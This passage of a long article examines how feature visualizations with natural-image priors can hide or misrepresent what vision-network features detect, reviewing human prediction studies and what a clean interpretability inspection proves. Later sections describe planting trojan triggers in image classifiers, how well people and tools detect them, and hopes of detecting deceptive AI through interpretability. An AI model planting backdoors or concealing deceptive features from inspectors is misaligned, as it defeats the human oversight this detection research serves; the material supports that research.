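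A metamer of a linear layer can look meaningless even if the layer's weights correspond to sensible patterns. Suppose an image consists of 150,000 numbers and the layer computes 1,000 weighted sums of them. Matching those sums fixes the image in only 1,000 directions. In the other 149,000, the image keeps the noise it started with. That noise doesn't affect the layer's output, but people see it, and it can obscure the patterns.

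For this reason, unrecognizable metamers and non-robust features give different reasons to doubt that a network processes images as people do. A non-robust feature is a pattern that the network uses and people overlook, so an explanation of the network's answer would have to include it. An unrecognizable metamer mainly shows differences between images that people notice but the network is insensitive to, and the explanation could leave those out.

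Feather and colleagues also tried a natural-image prior by penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels while making metamers for AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. People recognized these metamers more often, but still far less often than photographs. Adversarial training of the network helped more. Training on images with random changes of the same size did not have this effect, so the benefit comes from choosing the changes adversarially.

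Resistance to attack doesn't fully explain the benefit. Across 26 vision networks, the more robust ones had more recognizable metamers. The correlation was 0.73, mostly because the adversarially trained networks scored higher on both measures. Among another 25 networks, all adversarially trained, the correlation was only 0.31 and could have been due to chance. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, yet people recognized the metamers of one much more often. That version blurs its activations slightly before it downsamples them, which reduces the artifacts from skipping positions. So part of the gap between people and networks may come from the layout of the layers, as the checkerboards in the gradient do.

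### How sharp the divide is

Feather and colleagues found that when people couldn't recognize a network's metamers, other networks also struggled to recognize them. One network may ignore patterns that another, with different weights, responds to. Much of the mismatch between human vision and a network therefore seems to be specific to that network, rather than a general difference between people and networks.

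The results also depend on how researchers search for equivalent images. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious (2025)* compares metamers with images from a search method that doesn't use gradients. For the late layers of ordinary networks, other networks recognized the images from the new method far more often, even though the metamers were closer to the original photographs. A network evidently treats many different images as equivalent, and some are much easier to recognize than others. Feather and colleagues' search found the noisy ones, but these don't show that everything the late layers respond to is alien to people. Nor would a recognizable image show the opposite.

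The observers in that comparison were networks, so people might not do as well. But they plausibly would, because Feather and colleagues found that networks and people tend to recognize the same metamers.

Their test also helps people by showing 16 categories on the screen. A person can score above chance on a badly distorted image by noticing, say, a round shape and choosing the most likely category. Someone looking at a picture of an unknown feature has no such list. The near-chance scores for late stages are more striking given this help, but the improved scores after adversarial training may therefore overstate how well people would describe the same images in their own words.

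### Detecting, naming and understanding

These experiments test different abilities. In the texture studies, people had to detect a pattern, and they could point to the strip without being able to say what distinguished it from the background. The people who looked at metamers had to name what they saw. Understanding a feature is a third ability, because it requires knowing what would raise or lower the feature's activation in a new image.

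A person can have one of these abilities without the others. Most people could name the dog's head in the picture from *Feature Visualization* without understanding that the unit responded mostly to fur. In the texture studies, people detected regularities that they would have struggled to describe.

Texture thresholds therefore provide direct evidence only about detection, so a low threshold doesn't mean that people will interpret a pattern correctly. A high threshold is a good reason to expect that people will miss a pattern, and they can't name or learn from a pattern in a picture without seeing it. For example, if a feature depends on a correlation between three neighbouring pixels, even a perfectly faithful picture of it may look like static to everyone who studies it.

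The numbers may not apply exactly to someone studying a feature visualization. The viewers in the texture studies saw each image for about a tenth of a second, knew what kind of difference to look for, and had usually practised for hours. A researcher can look at a picture for several minutes, but doesn't know in advance which of its regularities matter. The studies were also small, with four and six viewers, though those in the later study agreed very closely about which textures were easier to see.

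People can also understand a pattern they can't see in the picture if they view it another way. For example, a graph of the linear unit's weights would clearly show the fine wave that the Gaussian prior makes invisible in the picture.

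## Whether natural-looking pictures help people predict a network

Someone who understands a feature can predict how strongly it will respond to new images. A prediction test can therefore reveal when a picture is easy to recognize but misrepresents the feature. If a unit responds to curved edges but its picture shows a bird, people who trust the picture will probably guess wrongly that a distant flock of birds activates the unit more than a round teapot does.

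*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

To measure how much a picture helps, we need to subtract people's accuracy without it, because they can often guess well without any explanation. If they are right 60% of the time without a picture and 68% with one, the picture adds 8 percentage points, even though 68% is 18 points above the 50% expected from a coin toss.

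### Synthetic pictures against photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first such test on units inside a network, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and others that activated it very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs they thought would activate the channel strongly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The references were either synthetic pictures, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, or real photographs, which the researchers included as a simple baseline.

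In the main experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic pictures and 92% with photographs. Without references they were correct close to 50% of the time, so synthetic pictures raised accuracy by about 30 points and photographs by about 40. Participants were also more confident with photographs and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average.

A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the advantage of photographs. When shown only one strongly activating reference image, participants scored 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph. Experts did no better than lay people. Participants did slightly better on channels hand-picked for their clear pictures than on random ones, but the difference could have been due to chance.

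Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy by taking the new photographs from the extremes of the channel's range, to find out how helpful the pictures could be at best. People can also score well by noticing things that merely accompany the cause of an activation. For example, someone who mistook one of InceptionV1's curve detectors for a clock detector would still do well whenever the strongly activating new photograph showed a clock. The detector's synthetic pictures, which show only curves, are closer to the cause but harder to match to a photograph.

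### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) removed this advantage in a later experiment, described in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. They placed one patch where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. Both copies showed the same scene, so recognizing a clock was no longer enough, and participants had to know which part of the scene mattered to the unit.

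The researchers recruited 323 people online and gave each of them either no references or one of four kinds: synthetic pictures, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. People scored 68% with synthetic pictures and 60% without references. With the other three kinds, they scored 66% to 67%, which is not significantly different from the score with synthetic pictures.

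Photographs lost the lead they had in the earlier task, which suggests that the lead came at least partly from matching whole scenes. But synthetic pictures did no better than photographs, although researchers had often recommended them because they isolate causes. Even the blurred photographs, which come close to showing the answer, helped no more than the other pictures. Two of the researchers took the test and scored about the same as the online participants, so lack of effort or expertise can't explain the low scores. Many units may respond to things that people struggle to pick out from nine examples of any kind.

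The 60% score without references shows how much people can guess from the photographs alone. Someone who assumes that units respond to objects will choose the copy in which the main object is still visible, and will often be right.

### More networks and larger ones

These two experiments used a single network from 2014. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the first kind of task on nine networks. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some had learned from 400 million images instead of about one million. The researchers chose 84 units at random from each network and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people.

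Photographs helped more than synthetic pictures in every network tested. With photographs, people were right about 80% of the time, whatever the size of the network or its training dataset. But scores fell sharply when the researchers made the task harder by choosing photographs with less extreme activations. The high scores are therefore evidence that people can recognize what a unit responds to most, not that they can predict its behaviour in general.

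With synthetic pictures, people tended to do worse on more accurate networks. This may be due more to the pictures than to the networks, because researchers had developed the method for generating the pictures mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the variety of the pictures for each network so that the pictures reached comparable activations, but they couldn't revisit all the other choices in the method.

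They also compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. Synthetic pictures of the adversarially trained network's units were cleaner, and they also helped people predict the network considerably more than the ordinary network's pictures did. Even for the adversarially trained network, though, photographs helped much more.

### Tests of MACO and VITAL

All of these synthetic pictures came from a method with fairly mild priors. Fel and colleagues tested whether MACO, which fixes the amplitude spectrum at its average in photographs, would do better. Participants again chose between two copies of a photograph with different parts covered. They were randomly assigned to see MACO's pictures with the transparency map, MACO's pictures without it, pictures from the older Fourier method, or no pictures. Everyone judged units from three networks, and the analysis covers 174 people.

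Compared with no pictures, MACO multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2 with the transparency map and about 2.5 without it (increases of 0.69 and 0.92 in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds). Someone who would be right 60% of the time without pictures would be right 75% of the time with the map version and 79% with the other. Both versions also did significantly better than the older method.

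The older method's pictures did not help significantly more than no pictures. But the published differences imply that they raised the log-odds by about 0.26, which would take the same person from 60% to 66%, close to the 68% in the earlier occlusion experiment. So the two studies' results are closer than they seem, and the older pictures probably help a little.

This is the best evidence that a stronger natural-image prior can improve prediction, but all the units were output units for categories such as hot dog, broccoli and cowboy boot. Anyone who recognized a hot dog in the picture knew which part of the photograph to look for, and the words "hot dog" might have worked just as well. Researchers have no such words for units inside a network. The study also had no group that saw photographs, so it can't show whether MACO has closed the gap that Borowski and colleagues found.

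Small choices in the task also have a large effect. In a pilot with 42 people, Fel and colleagues placed the harmless patch where it reduced the activation least, as the 2021 experiment had. It often landed on the background, and people without any pictures were right 83% of the time. For the main study, the researchers moved this patch to another object or to another part of the same one. They also excluded 17 people who scored significantly below chance. Those people may have misunderstood the instructions, but pictures that consistently misled people would produce the same low scores.

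Görgün and colleagues used a similar task with 42 people to test VITAL, which generates images whose internal activations match those of real photographs. The study also covered nine randomly chosen neurons in a ResNet50.

| Method | Output units | Inner neurons |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | not available |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Fourier | 90.5% | 87.3% |

VITAL did best on the inner neurons, but Görgün and colleagues report no results for people who saw no pictures. Given the 83% in the MACO pilot, it is hard to know how much any of these methods helped. The differences between methods are also small. If each person judged three inner neurons per method, the percentages correspond to 120, 112 and 110 correct answers out of 126, and one or two unusual neurons could explain the differences.

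In the MACO study, the two methods in the last two rows differed in their random transformations as well as in how they treated amplitudes. Görgün and colleagues gave both methods the same settings except for the fixed amplitudes, and the difference in their scores almost vanished. Some of MACO's earlier advantage may therefore have come from its other settings. But scores this close to 100% leave little room for a difference, so a harder version of the test could still find one.

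### Guessing by elimination

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) identifies a flaw in the task that Borowski and colleagues introduced. Participants see what a unit does not respond to as well as what it does. In one example, the weakly activating photographs showed corn, so a participant could reject the new photograph with corn in it and choose the other one without any idea of what the unit detects.

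Colin and colleagues measured the effect by replacing the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These show almost nothing about what the unit detects, so people who relied on them should have scored at chance, 50%. They scored clearly above that for both networks, with 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 people, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (46 people, 1,840 trials).

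In the 2023 study, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting what they could achieve with uninformative references leaves about 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 for ViT-B/32, which makes ViT-B/32 look easier to interpret instead of ResNet-50.

Elimination might also explain part of the advantage of photographs over synthetic pictures, since corn is easier to rule out after seeing photographs of it than after seeing a synthetic image. But elimination can't easily explain the whole advantage, because photographs still led by 8 points when Borowski and colleagues showed a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones.

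### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two other tasks, which they applied to SAE features from six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B were trained on labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on very large collections for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with text. The researchers chose features that mattered for classifying a fixed set of 559 images, and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

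For every feature, participants saw a MACO picture, nine strongly activating photographs and a heatmap for each photograph that marked where the feature responded. In the pointing task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. Let $p$ be the share of the new photograph's pixels with a weaker response than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share with a response below the average. The score is

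$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\, p/p_\mu & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[4pt] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose 80% of the pixels have a below-average response. A click on a pixel with a stronger response than 95% of the others scores 0.875, and a click on one with a stronger response than only 40% scores 0.25. Clicks scattered evenly over the photograph would score 0.35 on average in this example, so the 0.5 that Colin and colleagues treat as the chance level is only approximately right.

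In the description task, people wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues used CLIP to measure how well each description fitted the parts of the nine photographs where the feature responded most. This score, which they call plausibility, is about 0.19 when the description belongs to a different feature. They also measured how closely people's descriptions of the same feature agreed. The table shows the pointing scores multiplied by 100.

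| Model | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People understood the features of ViT-B better than those of the four foundation models, which are about the same size. A model's accuracy at classifying photographs did not predict how well people understood its features. People did better with models whose features respond in small, well-defined areas, perhaps because it is hard to point to or name what a feature detects when it responds across half the image. The correlation between how localized a model's features are and its pointing score was 0.91, though across only six models.

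DINOv2 showed the clearest gap between how legible its features seemed and how well people understood them. People were most confident about its features, yet it came last in pointing and agreement and second to last in plausibility. Its lead in confidence over ViT-B was only 0.07, so the safer conclusion is that people felt about equally sure of features they understood well and features they understood badly. A researcher's feeling of having understood a picture is therefore poor evidence that they understood it correctly.

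The pointing scores depend partly on the heatmap method. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with a different one, ViT-B stayed first, but ViT-S fell from second to fourth and SigLIP replaced DINOv2 in last place. The experiment also had no group that clicked without seeing an explanation. The features mattered for classification, so many probably responded to the main object, and someone who always clicked on that object might have scored well.

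These results do not isolate the effect of MACO's prior, because participants always saw its pictures beside photographs and heatmaps. The photographs may have provided nearly all the help, or a misleading synthetic picture may have lowered some scores. Researchers could test this by repeating the pointing task without the synthetic picture, or with one made using a different prior.

### Why clear pictures can still be wrong

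Several studies have asked people to judge the pictures rather than predict the network's behavior. In the main user study for VITAL, 58 volunteers rated from 1 to 5 how well pictures of output units matched a category name, rated how well pictures of inner neurons matched photographs that activated those neurons, and described other pictures of output units in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. Descriptions of its pictures were much closer to the correct category name than descriptions of pictures from MACO or DeepInversion, with a median similarity more than 0.2 higher.

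The free descriptions are the most informative part, since nobody told the participants what to look for and their answers can be checked against the category name. But the name is only what the unit is supposed to detect, so people could describe a picture as "cow" even if the unit responds to the grass around cows. The comparison with photographs is even weaker evidence, because VITAL has an advantage when people judge how well its pictures match the kind of photographs it imitates.

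Zhou and colleagues avoided that problem, because their raters, four people and two AI models, saw neither category names nor reference photographs when they judged how clearly each set of pictures shared a concept. EnergyDPS, which uses a diffusion model as its prior, got the highest ratings from both the people and the AI models. GPT-5.4's ratings averaged 2.90 for EnergyDPS and 2.09 for MACO, and Gemini's averaged 3.09 and 2.57. This agreement makes it unlikely that the result depends on the taste of four people. But AI models trained on photographs and human descriptions could easily rate natural-looking pictures higher, as people do.

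A clarity rating depends only on the pictures and the person looking at them, so it can't show whether what that person sees activates the feature. Agreement between viewers has the same weakness, because a prior can mislead them all in the same way. The plausibility measure in the study by Colin and colleagues only partly solves this problem. It compares a description with photographs that activate the feature, but a wrong description such as "bird" will fit well if most of those photographs happen to contain birds.

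Ratings are still useful for finding bad pictures, since nobody can learn much from a picture that makes no sense. Researchers could turn a rating study into a prediction test by asking participants, after they describe the pictures, which of two new images activates the feature more. They would then check the answers against the network's actual activations.

### What photographs cannot test

Even the results of a prediction test depend on which images people judge. Every prediction experiment described here used photographs, some with a patch over them. Borowski and colleagues say that people who use these explanations in practice need to understand how networks respond to natural images. Photographs are a sensible choice for that reason, but they also favour natural-image priors.

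The linear units with a coarse and a fine wave show how large this effect can be. Suppose a viewer sees only the coarse wave in a unit's picture and predicts the response to two random photographs from that wave alone. If both waves vary independently and follow bell curves, the viewer chooses correctly with probability

$$1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sigma_{\text{fine}}}{\sigma_{\text{coarse}}}$$

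where each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that wave's contribution to the response. For the unit with equal weights, the ratio is 1/16 and the viewer is right 98% of the time. The picture would pass the test almost perfectly, although it hides half of what the unit weights. For the unit with a fine weight 16 times larger, the ratio is 1 and the viewer is right 75% of the time, which would still look like a good result. If the two images differed only in the fine wave, the viewer would have to guess for both units.

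To detect the patterns a prior hides, researchers would have to include images that differ only in those patterns, such as a photograph and a slightly altered copy. But if people can't see the difference, they will score 50% however accurate the explanation is. A low score could then mean that the picture is unfaithful, or that it is faithful but people can't see enough to use it. Researchers could separate these possibilities by showing people a measurement alongside each image, such as the energy at each frequency.

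### Scores that replace people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to measure interpretability automatically. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, start from the idea that an interpretable feature responds to images that resemble one another. For each feature, they take the five images in a collection that activate it most and average the similarity between every pair. They compare three measures of similarity: average colour, category label, and LPIPS, which is based on the two images' activations in another vision network.

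To check the LPIPS measure, Klindt and colleagues built a simulated participant for the task from the 2023 study. It chooses whichever of the two new photographs is most similar to any of the nine strongly activating photographs. Its choices matched those of real participants fairly well for the early layers of a ResNet50, with a score of up to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The match was worse for later layers, so they limited most of their analysis to an early one.

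This check compares the simulated participant with people, not with the network. If people consistently misunderstood a unit, a measure that reproduced their mistake would pass. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) likewise proposes automatic scores for qualities such as the clarity of a feature's examples, and compares them with human perception in a user study. That is the right comparison for a score meant to measure how interpretable a feature seems to people, but it doesn't show whether their interpretation is correct.

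Scores based on similarity can also be biased toward patterns that people notice easily. Suppose a feature responds to a fine weave that appears in a basket, a jacket and a garden chair. Its top images look different, so it gets a low score even though it responds to only one pattern. Another feature responds to golf balls, and it gets a high score largely because all its top images show green lawns. A non-robust feature would probably score lowest, because its top images may share nothing that people, or a measure designed to agree with people, can detect.

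The choice of similarity also affects the conclusions. Klindt and colleagues used clustering to find new directions in a layer's activations, and these scored higher than single neurons on all three kinds of similarity. But in simulated choices, the improvement was largest for colour and smallest for category, so a researcher who used only colour would have judged the new directions much more favourably than one who used only category.

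In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel developed a similar automatic measure. According to Colin and colleagues, it correlates with human results, and most of the differences it finds between networks come from a few units that are very hard to interpret. Colin and colleagues link those units to superposition. Some of them may instead respond consistently to something the measure can't detect, and a similarity score alone can't distinguish these two explanations.

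*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) identifies shortcuts in the structure of evaluation data that can inflate automatic scores for written explanations.

### Familiar labels for unfamiliar features

Features can also pass tests with people and still differ from the concepts people use to describe them. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) compares the properties behind human and network judgements of how similar objects are. The researchers broke each set of judgements into dimensions, such as how animal-like or round an object is. Many of the network's dimensions looked interpretable and seemed to match human ones, and experiments with people supported this impression.

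When compared directly with the human dimensions, however, the network's dimensions only approximated them and were less consistent. People relied mainly on meaning, whereas the network relied much more on appearance. For example, a network dimension that people would call "animal" might also be high for a fur coat and low for a fish.

Someone who had seen only the strongest examples of such a dimension would correctly choose a dog over a lamp, but would be much less likely to choose the coat over the fish. A natural-image prior could make them more likely to wrongly choose the fish by turning a patch of fur into a whole animal.

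## What the bias means for safety claims

Suppose a hospital is considering a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, and an inspector studies pictures of the network's features to judge whether it is safe. The inspector might claim that one feature detects cloudy lung tissue. A stronger claim is that the network will recognize pneumonia at another hospital because it relies on this feature. The strongest is that the network has no dangerous features, such as one that responds to a particular scanner's grain instead of the disease.

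A natural-image prior can undermine all three claims to different degrees. If the lung feature also responds to scanner grain, a smoothness penalty may hide that response and leave the inspector's description incomplete. The inspector can still test the description by running X-rays with and without the grain through the network.

The claim about the other hospital needs more support, because a correct description of a feature doesn't show that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists assuming that it does as a common mistake, since a feature can have a clear meaning and play no causal part in what the network does next. But the claim is still testable, because X-rays from the other hospital can prove its prediction wrong.

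A claim that a network has no dangerous features covers every feature, including those whose pictures made no sense. A feature that detects scanner grain might look like a grey blur, and the inspector would probably move on without testing it. The mistake could then last until the hospital bought a new scanner. Networks can predict patients' race from X-rays, which shows that such hidden signals exist.

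### Hopes of ruling out danger

Some researchers have hoped to make the strongest kind of safety claim about advanced AI, that a network will never, for example, deliberately deceive people. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2022), Elhage and colleagues call the ability to list every feature a promising tool for showing this. They add that a network that understands the world will need some representation of deception, so finding one proves little. A more useful claim would be that no deception feature takes part in certain of the network's computations. They also want explanations that hold for unusual inputs, for which pictures made with a natural-image prior are least informative.

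In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes the long-term aim of a "brain scan" that would very probably reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei acknowledges that much work remained. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized language model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

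*The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* questions the strong assumptions behind a plan to list all of a network's features and check whether each is safe. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards but changed position in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Nanda asks anyone who has searched for deception and found none, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" The essay recommends interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards. It also predicts that interpretability will never be truly reliable, though Nanda is not very confident in that forecast.

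*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's move away from trying to understand networks completely and towards work it can test on concrete tasks. Researchers elsewhere are also cautious. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many universities.

### What an empty search is worth

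How much an inspection that finds nothing should reassure us depends on how often it would have found something. Let $p$ be the probability that a network contains a harmful feature, and $d$ the probability that the inspection would reveal it. Assume that the inspection never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability of a harmful feature falls from $p$ to

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

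If 100 of 1,000 networks contain a harmful feature, $p$ is 10%. An inspection with a detection rate of 90% catches 90 of the harmful networks and passes the other 910 networks, of which 10, or about 1.1%, are harmful. With a detection rate of 30%, the inspection passes 970 networks, of which 70, or about 7.2%, are harmful, which is not far below the original 10%.

An inspection reveals a dangerous feature only if the method isolates the feature, the picture shows what drives it, and the viewer recognizes the danger. If each happens 90% of the time, independently, the detection rate is $0.9^3$, or about 73%. A prior that hides unnatural-looking features lowers the chance that the picture shows what drives the feature, by an unknown amount. If that chance fell to 40%, the detection rate would be about 32%. Viewers may not notice the problem, because people can feel sure about features they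 have misunderstood, as Colin and colleagues found.

On Amodei's numbers, if a method has isolated 30 million features out of a billion, and a harmful feature is no more likely than any other to be among them, the detection rate is at most 3%. By the same calculation, a clean result would lower the risk from 10% to only about 9.7%.

A prior also changes which harmful features go undetected. Suppose that 80 of the 100 harmful features look natural, and the inspection reveals 90% of these but only 10% of the other 20. It then misses 8 natural-looking features and 18 unnatural-looking ones. Unnatural-looking features are a fifth of all the harmful features but more than two-thirds of those missed. Repeating the same inspection would miss most of them again.

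### Triggers that researchers planted

Researchers can measure a detection rate only if they know what there is to find. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, therefore planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50. A trojan, also called a backdoor, makes a network give a specific wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears in the image. They did this by training the network further on ImageNet photographs, a small fraction of which they had altered or mislabelled. The last column of the table shows how often the triggers worked.

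| Kind of trigger | Example | Triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| A small picture pasted into the photograph | A smiley face makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| A style applied to the whole photograph | A piggy bank in the style of jellybeans becomes a "ruler" | 82–100% |
| An object already in the photograph | A fork makes the network answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

The researchers then used nine methods to make or find pictures of whatever would cause each wrong answer. A thousand people tried to identify the triggers from these pictures, with eight options per trojan, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A separate group of 100 people saw each method's pictures, and another 100 saw the pictures from all nine.

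Even with the best method, people identified the right trigger only 49% of the time. If those who didn't recognize a trigger guessed at random, about 42% recognized it. At that detection rate, an inspection that found no trigger would lower a 10% risk to about 6%.

Methods with strong priors did well. Two of the best used an image generator to make patches that change the network's answer when pasted into other photographs. Another, SNAFUE, searched a collection of real images for patches that the network represents in a similar way. TABOR, an older method for recovering triggers, and the Fourier method from *Feature Visualization* were among the worst.

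These methods differ in more than their priors, because the patch methods test their pictures inside other photographs and the Fourier method doesn't. A fairer comparison is between two versions of activation maximization for the output unit. The version that drew the image with a small pattern-generating network was among the best methods, while the Fourier version failed. So how the image is constructed can make a large difference, even for the same unit.

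The experiment can't show how often a prior hides an unnatural-looking feature, because the researchers chose triggers that the general public would easily recognize. They note that the most worrying triggers in security are those people can't see. They also warn that networks learn planted trojans unusually strongly, so real flaws may be much harder to find.

No method succeeded with the style triggers, although these worked on the network far more often than the object triggers did. A feature can therefore strongly affect a network and still be very hard for people to find. A single average detection rate can hide this problem. The best method averaged 49%, but if people merely guessed on the four style triggers, its rate on the other eight would be about 67%.

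### Secret triggers

In a later competition on the same benchmark, described in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a method that fine-tunes an image generator beat the 49% record. Entrants also had to identify four secret triggers, all everyday objects: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. The image-generator method and another called TextCAVs found all four. TextCAVs translates each word in a long list into a direction in the network's activations and measures how sensitive the network is to that direction, without making any pictures.

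Both methods compared the network with a normal one, which makes it much easier to separate the planted trigger from everything else the network associates with a category. SNAFUE found only the spoon. For the trigger that made the network answer "punching bag", its entrant guessed boxing gloves, which a normal network might well associate with punching bags. An inspector looking for an accidental flaw usually has no clean copy of the network for comparison.

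One entry, Prototype Generation, used very weak priors to avoid pictures that look sensible but misrepresent the network. Its creators identified three of the four triggers but mistook the fourth, a potted plant, for a Christmas tree. Weak priors can evidently reveal familiar objects too. The organizers think the method may be especially good at showing uncommon features, but the secret triggers didn't test this. Style triggers remained hard to identify, perhaps because the methods can't show them clearly or because people can't interpret them.

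### Networks with other kinds of flaw

To study flaws beyond trojans, Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested whether feature visualizations of 24 abnormal networks differed from those of 12 normal ones. They used caricatures, which visualize everything a layer represents about a given photograph. A program compared the images, and a visualization method counted as detecting a flaw if the abnormal network's images stood out more than those of any normal network.

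Caricatures detected all ten networks with drastic changes, such as training on very noisy images. The table shows their results for the 14 networks with subtler flaws, alongside results for integrated gradients, which marks the pixels of a photograph that affect the answer.

| Flaw | Networks | Detected by caricatures | Detected by integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoor | 6 | 6 | 1 |
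| Category number printed on some training photographs | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| One category missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in training photographs | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The detection rate for caricatures ranges from 100% to zero, depending on the flaw. They detected every backdoor, which is encouraging because they used the usual natural-image priors. But detecting that a network is abnormal is easier than finding out why. Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the caricatures stood out more for photographs that contained the trigger. Guessing would score 50% on this test. The scores were between 37% and 60% in the three earliest layers they examined, and between 69% and 93% in the latest.

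Automatic methods can search for triggers without anyone having to recognize them. A US intelligence research programme tested such methods for several years. According to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the most successful approach was arguably trigger inversion, which works backwards from a network's behaviour to the trigger. The programme also found that networks often develop similar weaknesses without an attacker, by learning misleading shortcuts from their training data. Removing a trojan completely without harming the network remains an unsolved problem.

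### From images to language

Nearly all of this evidence comes from vision networks, whereas Amodei and Nanda are mainly concerned with language models. Text has no amplitude spectrum, so neither the findings about particular image priors nor the detection rates carry over. Reese and colleagues report that detection methods that work for images often fail for language, and that adapting one took their teams a lot of work.

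The more general worry also applies to language models, whose features researchers often describe by reading the text that activates them most. Elhage and colleagues note that many neurons in language models look interpretable when judged this way but also respond to other things, often more weakly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that features with harmless-sounding descriptions can still influence deceptive behaviour. Someone who checked only the features with sinister descriptions would miss them.

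Tests with flaws planted in language models have also had some encouraging results. The same survey reports that researchers could detect hidden deceptive behaviour from a model's activations even though standard tests of its outputs had missed it. At Anthropic, one team gave a model a flaw and several other teams tried to find it. Amodei reports that multiple teams succeeded, some using interpretability tools. These results show that looking inside a model can help, but they don't measure how often it would reveal flaws that nobody planted.

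### Using several priors

An inspection that uses one prior can find features that an inspection using another prior misses. Suppose two inspections each have a detection rate of 30%. If they miss the same features, using both leaves the risk at 7.2%. If their misses are independent, the risk falls to about 5.2%, and if they never find the same feature, to about 4.3%. An inspector should therefore choose methods that miss different features, even if one of them produces less attractive pictures.

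In the experiment with 12 trojans, people did best when shown the pictures from all nine methods, though the advantage over the best single method was small enough to be due to chance. Denain and Steinhardt's results show a clearer benefit. Caricatures and integrated gradients together detected all ten networks with backdoors or printed numbers, while caricatures alone detected seven and integrated gradients alone detected five. Neither method detected the missing categories or blurred faces, so combining them didn't help there.

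### Reporting what remains unexplained

*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends that inspectors state what share of the features they examined and which tools they used. They should then limit their conclusion to those features, writing that they found no deception among them, not that there is none.

A report that relies on pictures of features should also count the illegible ones. Suppose an inspector looks at 10,000 features and can make sense of 7,000. If a harmful feature is equally likely to be any of the 10,000, the inspector has at most a 70% chance of detecting it, however well they understand the legible ones. The chance may well be lower, because a harmful feature that looks unnatural is more likely to be among the other 3,000. An illegible share of 30% is plausible, since an AI rater saw no reasonably clear concept in about a quarter of the SAE features that Zhou and colleagues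 pictured.

Counting illegible features also removes an incentive to strengthen the prior until every picture looks recognizable. Counting them doesn't help with pictures that are clear but wrong, so Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network rather than to confirm claims about it.

### Testing causes

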